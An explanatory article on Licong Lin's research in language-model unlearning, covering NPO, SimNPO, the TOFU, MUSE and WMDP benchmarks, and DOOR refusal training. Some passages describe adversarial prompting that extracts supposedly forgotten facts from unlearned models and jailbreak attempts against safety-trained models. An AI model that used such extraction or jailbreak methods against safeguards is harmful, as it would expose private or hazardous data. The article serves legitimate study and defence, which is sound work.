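# Licong Lin's work on negative preference optimization, machine unlearning and learning theory

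## Who is Licong Lin, and what is unlearning?

Licong Lin is a researcher in statistics and machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley. Machine unlearning is the task of making a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. With colleagues, Lin developed negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method for language models, and later a simpler version, SimNPO. Lin also proves theorems about transformers, the kind of neural network used in current language models, and about why error falls as models and datasets grow.

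According to a résumé dated March 2024, Lin studied statistics at Peking University from 2017 to 2021, earning a bachelor's degree, and began a doctorate in statistics at Berkeley in August 2021, advised by Song Mei and Peter Bartlett. Lin was a fifth-year student there in the 2025–26 academic year. Lin's stated interests are the statistical foundations of AI and using theory to "build mathematically motivated algorithms for AI alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Lin does not appear to have made any public statement on AI risk or policy.

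Much of Lin's earlier work is in statistical inference. With Koulik Khamaru and Martin Wainwright, for example, Lin studied how to draw valid conclusions from data when earlier results determined what the experimenter measured next. In 2023, Lin, Yu Bai and Mei developed a theory of how transformers can learn to make decisions from examples in their input. Lin's projects on unlearning and on scaling laws (formulas for how test error falls as model size and data size grow) both started in January 2024. The *Licong Lin* page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, also lists a 2025 paper on the safety training of language models, with Lin as the fifth of seven authors.

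The unlearning methods are joint work. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) lists Ruiqi Zhang and Lin as equal contributors, with Bai, then at Salesforce, and Mei as co-authors. Zhang comes first because the paper puts the more junior author earlier. Chongyu Fan, Jiancheng Liu and Lin share first authorship of the SimNPO paper, whose seven authors also include Zhang and Mei.

### What it means for a model to unlearn

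A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge amount of internet data, and it memorises parts of that data. Zhang and colleagues say that a model may therefore print somebody's social security number, reproduce passages from a copyrighted book such as a Harry Potter novel, or, as an assistant for biologists, help someone past an obstacle in building a biological weapon. They also read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as requiring applications to support the deletion of information in training samples when a user asks for it.

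Deleting a file from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. The file's influence is somewhere in the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody can simply look up which ones to erase. Unlearning is therefore defined by how the model behaves. The training data is divided into the forget set, whose influence should be removed, and the retain set, which is everything else. The retrained model is the one we would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning alters the original model, called the reference model, and succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves like the retrained one.

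Under this definition, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question about a deleted person has not unlearned that person, because a retrained model would probably not answer that way. Language models often guess when they lack a fact, so the retrained model would tend to give a fluent wrong answer. A conspicuous refusal might even suggest to an observer that something was being hidden. Zhang and colleagues consider refusals tolerable when the aim is only to stop unwanted output, but not when the aim is to imitate the retrained model.

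In another respect the definition is rather lax, because it concerns data, and the same fact can appear in many documents. If a retained textbook explains what a deleted article explained, the retrained model still learns it, and a perfectly unlearned model would retain it too. That seems right when a person withdraws their own records, but less clearly right for weapons knowledge, where a developer presumably wants the ability removed whichever documents it came from.

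The retrained model is the standard for unlearning, but producing it means repeating the whole training run for every deletion request. Earlier researchers found methods that need less computation and have mathematical guarantees, but these require the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods for language models lack such guarantees. They fine-tune the existing model (train it a little further) to try to bring it close to the retrained one.

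### Gradient ascent and the retain loss

The most direct of these methods is gradient ascent. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, averaged over the data. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

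where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}$ stands for the average over the forget set. Each step makes the memorised answers a little less probable. The thought behind it is that the model reached its present state by descending this loss, so climbing back up should approximately undo the descent.

Gradient ascent undoes the original training only approximately, because that training mixed the forget set with the rest of the data, and what the model learned from one affected what it learned from the other. The loss also has no upper limit. A model that gives a memorised answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on it. The loss rises to 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and to 23 at one in ten billion. The retrained model falls somewhere along that range, giving the answers a low but not minuscule probability, and the formula has no term that stops the training there. In practice, gradient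 ascent often overshoots and wrecks the model's general abilities. Zhang and colleagues call this failure catastrophic collapse, and they designed NPO to slow it down.

A common remedy is to add a second term, the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

This is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. With both terms, the model trains on the material it should keep while it loses the material it should not. The developer has to choose how much weight to give each term and needs access to at least some of the retain set, which gradient ascent alone does not require. Other methods add training on substitute answers to the forget-set questions, such as "I don't know", or a penalty when the model's predictions on the retain set drift from the reference model's.

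### Direct preference optimization

NPO takes its starting point from elsewhere, namely from the methods that developers use to teach a chatbot which answers people like. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example consists of a prompt and two answers: $y_w$, which a human judge preferred, and $y_l$, which the judge rejected. For each answer DPO takes the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's. A ratio of 2 means that the model has become twice as likely to give that answer as it was at the start. Training then pushes the preferred answer's ratio above the rejected answer's, by minimising

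$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the ratios. With $\beta = 1$, both ratios start at 1 and the loss on a pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer's ratio rises to 2 and the rejected answer's falls to a half, the loss drops to 0.22. Moving the ratios further apart reduces the loss by less and less because the loss cannot go below zero, whereas gradient ascent does not level off in this way.

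A forget set is like a preference dataset that contains only the rejected answers, the ones the model should stop giving. NPO therefore keeps the part of the DPO loss that deals with the rejected answer and drops the rest.

### TOFU and its two scores

To find out whether an unlearning method works, a researcher needs a retrained model to compare against, but retraining a full-size language model is too expensive. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, that avoids this problem by using invented people. It contains profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, all generated by GPT-4. Since nobody had written about these authors before, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's data.

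The experimenter fine-tunes a chat model on all 4,000 pairs, then applies an unlearning method to remove what it learned about some of the authors. The retrained model takes little compute to produce, because the experimenter only has to fine-tune the original chat model on the remaining authors. Zhang and colleagues ran their TOFU experiments on two A100 graphics processors, with a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. This setup is convenient but less realistic, because the facts to forget come from short, recent fine-tuning, and facts that appeared many times in a model's main training may be harder to remove.

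TOFU's standard tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which means 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). None of the methods that Maini and colleagues first tried unlearned effectively. Researchers still adopted the benchmark widely, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

One of its two scores, model utility, measures how well the model still performs outside the forget set. According to *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), it combines performance on the remaining invented authors, real writers and other facts about the world. This score is needed because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything could otherwise seem to have unlearned well.

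The other score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set. For each question, the evaluator computes a truth ratio for each model, which compares the probability the model gives to some wrong answers with the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two models' truth ratios could plausibly come from the same distribution. For every possible value, it compares the share of each model's ratios at or below that value, and it records the largest difference between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two distributions were the same. TOFU uses this p-value as the forget quality, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

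Researchers usually hope for a low p-value, because it is evidence of a difference. On TOFU they hope for a high one, but a high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. The models may really be alike, or there may have been too few questions to reveal how they differ.

The test is a good deal easier to pass on the 1% TOFU task, which has only 40 questions. By the standard formula, the widest gap between the two lists can then reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues sampled, the limit is about 11 points. This is probably part of the reason why scores on the 1% task are so high. The method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* scored 0.99 on it, and one of the six methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) scored 0.999. Neither figure means that 99% of the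 information has gone, or that there is a 99% chance that it has. A very low score, such as 0.001, is easier to interpret, because it means the two models almost certainly behave differently on these questions.

Even with many questions, the test would measure only what the truth ratio captures. In *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues argue that forget quality depends heavily on which reference answers the evaluator chooses, so it may obscure whether a model has forgotten anything. They prefer to compare how the unlearned and retrained models function as a whole. Another approach is to attack the model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* used a second language model to write and refine prompts that might extract the deleted facts from unlearned models, while a third model scored the replies for leaks. With attacks of this sort, researchers at Microsoft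 and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

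## How does negative preference optimization work, and what did its first tests show?

NPO is designed to fix a failure of gradient ascent called catastrophic collapse. Zhang and colleagues showed this failure by running gradient ascent by itself on the 5% TOFU task for ten passes over the forget set. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, while model utility dropped quickly to zero. The model's predictions moved further and further from the reference model's, until it answered questions with gibberish.

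Stopping early helps only if the developer knows when to stop. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict the right moment on another task.

### Why gradient ascent keeps going

Gradient ascent causes trouble partly because its loss has no lower bound and partly because its steps get stronger as the model forgets. In a simple classifier that scores each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities, gradient ascent pushes down the score of a memorised answer in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model still gives that answer. This factor rises from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, and it stays close to 1 as $p$ falls further.

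In ordinary training, the same factor makes updates smaller as the model gets the answer right. Gradient ascent instead pushes most weakly on the examples the model remembers best and most strongly on those it has already forgotten. Once it has forgotten an example, each further step shifts its output by about the same amount. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) extends the analysis to feedforward neural networks, where gradient ascent can make the weights and gradients of the final layer grow without bound.

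Zhang and colleagues suspect that some drift is unavoidable in any method that tries to reverse training. With NPO, they aimed to make this drift much slower.

### From DPO to NPO

NPO treats every forget-set answer as a rejected answer in DPO's sense. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ for the ratio of the current model's probability for the memorised answer to the reference model's. Deleting the preferred answer from the DPO loss leaves

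$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\right].$$

This is the same as pretending that the preferred answer's ratio always stays at 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The next step uses the identity $-\log\sigma(-t) = \log(1+e^t)$. Here $t = \beta\log r$, so $e^t = r^\beta$. Zhang and colleagues also double the result, which gives the NPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

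With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss starts at about 13.9, when $r = 1$, and approaches zero as the memorised answers become improbable. It cannot go lower. A floor would not be much use if the model rushed towards it at full speed, though, so the more important matter is how the push fades on the way down. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[W\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta + 1}.$$

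Without the $W$, this is the gradient that gradient ascent uses, so NPO is gradient ascent with each example weighted by its own $W$. This weight starts at 1, because the loss is doubled, and shrinks as the example's probability falls below its starting value.

| Ratio $r$ | $W$ at β = 0.01 | $W$ at β = 0.1 | $W$ at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.89 | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
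| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.77 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

For example, at $\beta = 0.1$ and $r = 10^{-10}$, $r^\beta$ is 0.1, so the entry is 0.2 divided by 1.1, or about 0.18. A ratio as small as 10⁻¹⁰ is ordinary for a whole answer, because a language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token of a 50-token answer becomes 63% as likely as it was, the whole answer's ratio is about 10⁻¹⁰.

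The table also shows why the method approaches gradient ascent when $\beta$ is near zero. Any positive number raised to a power close to zero is close to 1, so $W$ approaches $2 \times 1/(1+1) = 1$ whatever the ratio, and it no longer weakens the push on an example as its probability falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss also approaches the gradient ascent loss, up to a constant that does not affect training. A large $\beta$ almost eliminates the push on an example after a modest fall in its probability.

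Forgetting can stop too soon, because the weight depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point and contains no information about where the retrained model would be. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024), the average weight on the 5% TOFU task fell close to zero shortly after the first pass through the data, and the model forgot little more after that. The paper interprets the weight as a form of early stopping that may leave the forgetting incomplete. According to *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), the weight also gives priority to some examples whose removal does little damage to retained knowledge. It does this imperfectly, and at $\beta = 1$ some of the examples whose removal did the most damage still had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

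### What Theorem 2 proves

Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO drifts more slowly in a setting simple enough to analyse. The model is a binary logistic classifier, which multiplies an input $x$ by its weights $\theta$ to get a score and converts the score to the probability of one of two labels. Training starts at $\theta_0$ and takes $t$ steps of size $\eta$ on $n$ forget examples. The theorem measures how far the model has moved by how much its scores on those examples have changed:

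$$D_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle x_i,\, \theta_t - \theta_0\rangle^2}.$$

Up to constants that do not depend on $t$, the result is

$$D_t^{\mathrm{GA}} \approx \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad D_t^{\mathrm{NPO}} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{\eta t}{n}\right).$$

Under gradient ascent the distance grows linearly with the number of steps, and under NPO it grows logarithmically.

The proof follows the score of a single example. Let $b$ be the amount by which training has shifted that score in the direction of forgetting. Gradient ascent adds a roughly constant amount $c$ to $b$ at every step. NPO adds $c$ multiplied by the weight. Once an answer is improbable, shifting its score by $b$ divides its probability by roughly $e^b$, so the weight shrinks like $e^{-\beta b}$. Treating the steps as continuous time gives the equation $db/dt = c\,e^{-\beta b}$, whose solution is

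$$b(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + \beta c t).$$

With $\beta$ and $c$ both set to 1 for illustration, gradient ascent moves the score by 1,000 in 1,000 steps, while NPO moves it by 6.9. After a million steps, NPO has moved it by 13.8. Zhang and colleagues call NPO "exponentially slower" in this sense. With enough steps, however, NPO still moves the score past any limit.

The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, that the inputs have bounded size, and that they are nearly orthogonal. Nearly orthogonal here means that the inner product of any two inputs is at most a small constant divided by $n$, so an update on one example barely affects the others. The twenty TOFU questions about a single author probably overlap too much to meet this last condition.

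An even larger gap is that $D_t$ counts only changes on the forget examples. It doesn't measure changes on the retain set, whether a language model still writes sensible sentences, or how close it is to the retrained model. A model could change slowly and still lose something it should have kept.

Later papers sometimes repeat the conclusion without these conditions. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), for example, says NPO diverges exponentially more slowly because its loss is bounded below. But a lower bound alone is not enough, because a loss that approached its bound more gradually would allow faster drift. The divergence is logarithmic because the weight shrinks exponentially. *IMU* (2025) is more careful. It derives a bound on drift that includes NPO's weights and explicitly avoids ranking the methods by speed.

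### The first experiments

The first test used artificial data, with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. The model computed 128 fixed features from each input and learned one weight per feature. Retraining such a model takes almost no computation, so Zhang and colleagues could directly measure how far each unlearned model's predictions were from the retrained model's.

Within 1,200 steps, every method came very close to the retrained model on the forget set except training on random labels, the counterpart here of answering "I don't know". The other methods differed on the retain set, where gradient ascent kept drifting away even with a retain loss, while NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off. DPO with a retain loss was also stable, but NPO achieved a better trade-off between the two sets. This experiment breaks one of the theorem's conditions because it has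 more forget examples than trainable weights, so NPO's slower drift evidently does not depend on that condition.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU and averaged results over five runs. They covered three versions of NPO: alone, with a retain loss, and with a penalty for drifting from the reference model on the retain set. On the 1% task, all three had near-perfect forget quality, and some competing methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. On the 5% task, only the NPO methods passed. On the 10% task, no method outside the NPO family reached 0.05, and only NPO with a retain loss stayed above it while largely preserving utility.

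For these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues evaluated each method at the epoch (pass through the forget set) where its forget quality peaked. A developer could not do that in practice, because computing forget quality requires the retrained model. If anything, the choice favors gradient ascent, whose peaks are brief. NPO's forget quality plateaued after several epochs, so its stopping time matters much less.

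Models trained with gradient ascent tended to repeat words or produce nonsense, and those trained with DPO or on "I don't know" answers often gave such answers to questions about common knowledge. Models trained with NPO and a retain loss gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions, much as a retrained model would.

NPO produces orderly replacement answers, which is a little surprising because its loss has no preferred answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, using the 5% task and two small Llama 3.2 models. They recorded the finished model's answers to held-out questions, then went back through training and estimated, every ten steps, whether the next NPO update would make those answers more likely. By their estimates, it did every time. So NPO seems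 to steer the model fairly steadily towards particular alternatives, although nobody has specified them.

### How the retain loss helped with forgetting

Zhang and colleagues expected the retain loss to protect utility, but did not expect it to improve forgetting as well. On the 10% task, they tried retain-loss weights from 0 to 5. Utility rose across this range, while forget quality rose up to a weight of 2 and then fell.

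They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The combination yields well-formed sentences with the wrong names, which the retrained model also produces and which score well on forget quality. A plausible explanation for the later decline is that AdamW, the optimiser they used, largely ignores the overall scale of the loss, so a heavier retain term leaves the NPO term with a smaller share of each update.

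This weight became decisive when the model had to forget more. When the task was to forget 20% or 30% of the authors, NPO with an untuned retain loss was still the only method with forget quality above 0.05. At 50%, or 100 of the 200 authors, it reached only about 0.001, although the other methods did much worse. Raising the retain weight to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. At 90%, a weight of 12 achieved the same.

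The results at 50% and 90% are impressive beside earlier methods that struggled at 10%, but I would read them with some caution. For every task above 10%, Zhang and colleagues computed forget quality on the standard 10% subset, because TOFU's published answer variants cover only those questions. They could also see the retrained model's scores while choosing the weights. At 90%, the retrained model was trained on only 20 of the invented authors, so it is presumably not very different from the original chat model, which was trained on none of them.

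The paper tests the method only on artificial data and TOFU. It mentions biological weapons as a reason for wanting unlearning but has no experiments on hazardous knowledge, and its conclusion leaves harder settings, such as adversarial prompts, to future work.

### DOOR: the same loss in safety training

Lin and Mei later worked with five colleagues to use NPO for a different purpose, training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Their method, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), starts from a criticism of DPO. Developers commonly use DPO for this kind of training, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the harmful reply as the rejected one.

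The criticism concerns the gradient. DPO multiplies its push towards the refusal and its push away from the harmful reply by the same weight. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the probability ratios of the refusal and the harmful reply, that weight is

$$\frac{r_l^{\beta}}{r_l^{\beta} + r_w^{\beta}}.$$

The weight starts at 0.5. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training drives the harmful reply's ratio down to 10⁻²⁰ while the refusal is no more likely than before, the weight falls to about 0.01. DPO has then almost stopped training the model to refuse, only because one particular harmful reply has become improbable, even though the model might still answer the request harmfully in other words.

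DOOR applies NPO to the harmful replies and separately trains on the refusals with an ordinary prediction loss, whose strength depends on how likely the refusal itself is. The refusal training includes cases where the model has already begun a harmful reply, so that it learns to break off. Another version gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most to a refusal. This goal differs from unlearning as defined in the TOFU experiments, where a refusal counts as a failure to imitate the retrained model.

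In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues found that DOOR made models considerably more resistant to attempts to extract harmful answers, including types of attempts absent from the training data. Because DOOR changes the refusal training as well as adding NPO, an advantage over DPO does not by itself show how much NPO contributes. There is some reason to doubt that NPO alone would be enough. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the researchers tried NPO on harmful answers without a set of safe ones, could not get it to work well even after much tuning, and dropped it from their comparison.

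An independent test of DOOR gave more mixed results. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, compared it with other methods using a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting, utility and privacy. On questions about hazardous biology, DOOR scored 0.48 with Llama-2-7B, against 0.32 for plain NPO. On the text of the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.17, against 0.72 for NPO, because it preserved the model's abilities but forgot very little. DOOR was designed to teach refusals, which may explain why it forgot so little.

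In four tests of whether an attacker could obtain harmful replies, DOOR reduced the success rate in three, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but increased it in the fourth, from 17.8% to 23.6%. It also raised the refusal rate on a test of excessive caution from 87.8% to 93.6%. These tests used a different model and different training data from the original DOOR experiments, so they do not refute the original results, but they suggest that DOOR's benefit depends a good deal on the setting.

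## What problems were later found, and did SimNPO fix them?

Later in 2024, Zhang, Lin and Mei worked with researchers at Michigan State University on *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which criticises NPO and proposes a replacement. The paper traces NPO's main weakness to the reference model, the starting point for unlearning. NPO's loss falls whenever the model moves further from the reference model, whether or not the example needs more forgetting. The paper calls this reference model bias.

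One consequence is that NPO can unlearn answers unevenly. The reference model had barely learned some of the forget-set answers and had memorized others. NPO can push the barely learned ones well past the point where the retrained model would have them, while leaving the memorized ones only partly forgotten. On the 5% TOFU task, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. Both figures are well above the 0.05 threshold, but short answers do seem to be harder for NPO to unlearn.

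The other consequence is that NPO at first behaves much like gradient ascent, because the weight meant to slow the drift starts at about 1 for every example. In Fan and colleagues' tests, NPO lost more utility in the early epochs than SimNPO did.

### Do memorised answers get a smaller weight?

Fan and colleagues explain the uneven effort partly by saying that strongly memorised answers get a smaller weight because the reference model gives them a high probability. This cannot be true at the first step, because the weight $W$ depends only on $r$, the ratio of the current probability to the reference model's, and every ratio is 1 before training. Memorised and unfamiliar answers therefore both start with a weight of exactly 1, and the criticism about timing depends on this too.

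Something like the claim does hold later on. On the 5% task, the average token probability of a forget-set answer is about 0.99 in the original model and 0.15 in the retrained one. Suppose a 50-token answer starts at 0.99 and $\beta$ is 0.1. By the time its average token probability has dropped to 0.39, $r$ is about 10⁻²⁰ and $W$ is about 0.02. NPO has then nearly stopped lowering the answer's probability, although it is still far above 0.15. NPO also gives full weight at the start to an answer that begins at 0.15, even though its probability doesn't need to be lowered.

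There is also a difference at the first step, but it comes from the $1-p$ factor in gradient ascent, which makes the update small wherever the model's probability $p$ is close to 1. NPO and SimNPO both keep that factor.

To test the effect of memorisation directly, Fan and colleagues split the 5% forget set in two, trained the original model on only one half, then unlearned both. NPO's forget quality was 0.00 on the half the model had memorised and 0.47 on the other. SimNPO's forget quality was 0.70 on both halves, and its utility was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for NPO.

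### How SimNPO changes the loss

Simply deleting the reference model's probability from NPO's weight would make the weight constant, which is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides by the length of the answer. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, the SimNPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

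The constant $\gamma$ demands an extra margin of forgetting. Raising it reduced utility in their tests, so they normally set it to zero. Write $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ for the average token probability (strictly, the geometric mean). With $\gamma = 0$, the gradient is again that of gradient ascent with a weight on each example, which is now

$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}.$$

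If $\beta = 2.5$ and the average token probability is 0.9, then $\bar p^{\,\beta}$ is about 0.77 and the second fraction is about 0.87. The weight is then about 0.17 for a 5-token answer and about 0.017 for a 50-token answer.

The gradient for a 50-token answer adds up the pushes on all 50 tokens. NPO's starting weights are nearly equal, so the long answer gets about ten times the total push of the short one. Dividing by length cancels this advantage and does not neglect long answers.

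The second fraction deals with memorisation. At an average token probability of 0.15 it is about 0.017, a fiftieth of its value at 0.9, so SimNPO largely leaves alone answers to which the model already assigns a low probability. SimNPO still has no information about what probability the retrained model would assign to those answers. The probability at which the push fades depends on $\beta$, which the developer has to choose.

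Weighting by length alone accounts for a good part of the improvement. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches $1/|y|$. Gradient ascent with this weight, combined with a retain loss, achieved much better forget quality than the unweighted version.

Fan and colleagues also compared the methods on artificial data from Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. A small transformer learned sequences that mostly stayed within one of three groups of states, and was then trained to forget two of the groups. When one of those two groups had sequences of 5 states and the other had sequences of 20, NPO damaged the retained group more than SimNPO did at the same level of forgetting on the short sequences. When the initial model had never seen one of the two groups, NPO treated the two less evenly than SimNPO did.

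### SimNPO's results on three benchmarks

On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO. Its utility was 0.58 against NPO's 0.57, while the original and retrained models both scored 0.62. The forgetting gap is smaller than it looks because forget quality is a p-value. With 200 questions, 0.79 corresponds to a largest difference of about 6.5 percentage points between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions, and 0.99 to about 4.4 points. On the 10% task, SimNPO had a clearer advantage in utility, 0.62 against 0.55, and its forget quality was 0.45 against 0.29.

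Two other forget-set scores in the preprint's TOFU results are hard to interpret. The column headings give them as one minus the overlap with the true answer and one minus its probability, so higher should mean more forgetting. On the 5% task, the original model scores 0.04 and 0.01, the retrained model 0.61 and 0.85, and SimNPO 0.28 and 0.03. If the headings are right, SimNPO left the answers almost as probable as they were before unlearning. But gradient ascent scores 0.00 on both, which would mean that the model still reproduced every answer word for word, even though gradient ascent tends to make models produce gibberish.

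Most likely, the rows for unlearned models contain the raw overlap and probability, without the subtraction. If so, SimNPO's overlap of 0.28 and probability of 0.03 are below the retrained model's 0.39 and 0.15, so it has forgotten somewhat more than it should.

MUSE, a second benchmark, uses real text: BBC news articles in one task and the Harry Potter books in the other. It scores how closely a model can reproduce passages and how well it answers questions about the forget set and the retain set. A further score, privacy leakage, measures how easily an outsider could tell that the forget set was once in the training data. Zero is ideal, and a large value in either direction gives the deletion away. On the news task the scores were:

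| Model | Passages reproduced | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | −98.7 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 108.9 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 72.9 |

Both methods almost eliminated word-for-word reproduction, reducing it well below the retrained model's level, but left much of the knowledge in place. After NPO, the model could still answer most of what the original model could. SimNPO did better, though the model also lost about a quarter of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

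On the books task, SimNPO lowered the score on forget-set questions from 58.3 to zero, while the retrained model scored 28.9. Its retain-set score was 48.3, about twice NPO's 23.7 but far below the retrained model's 74.5. SimNPO's privacy leakage on this task is −31.17 in the preprint's text but −19.82 in its table. Both figures are closer to zero than the original model's −56.32.

Fan and colleagues tuned SimNPO on MUSE but used the benchmark's settings for NPO, so unequal tuning may explain part of the difference between the two methods' results.

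WMDP, the third benchmark, tests the kind of hazardous knowledge that Zhang and colleagues gave as a reason for unlearning. The SimNPO paper's appendix reports results on its multiple-choice biology questions. NPO and SimNPO both cut accuracy on these from 65% to 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 59% to 44% with NPO and to 48% with SimNPO.

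RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget data, left hazardous-biology accuracy slightly higher, at 32%, but kept MMLU at 57%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of utility is inevitable with SimNPO because it still works by driving the model away from its earlier state.

### NPO and SimNPO in other researchers' tests

By 2025 NPO was one of the standard methods against which researchers compared new ones. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) added it to a shared software library and ranked eight methods on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, allowing each method 27 tuning trials.

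Their overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, so one very low component makes the whole score low. The privacy component measures how closely the model resembles the retrained one when someone tries to work out what was in its training data.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
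| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO came first, just ahead of RMU at 0.52. Without privacy in the score, NPO (0.69) ranks above SimNPO (0.49), and gradient ascent with a retain loss comes first at 0.87. This second ranking favors forgetting too much. The retrained model, which the others are supposed to match, would score only about 0.47 by the same formula.

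SimNPO's lead is therefore meaningful if the aim is to match the retrained model, but it depends on the tuning. Dorna and colleagues chose settings using only forgetting and utility, because a developer would have no retrained model from which to compute privacy. Choosing settings this way may have made NPO forget too much.

Two comparisons from 2026 are less favourable. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested twelve methods on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions with Llama-3.1-8B. SimNPO forgot slightly more than NPO, reducing accuracy by 32.0% of its original value against 29.4%, but both forgot less than RMU, which reduced it by 48.4%. SimNPO also did more damage than NPO to neighbouring subjects that the model should have kept, such as virology and computer security, where accuracy fell by 22.9% with SimNPO and 16.4% with NPO.

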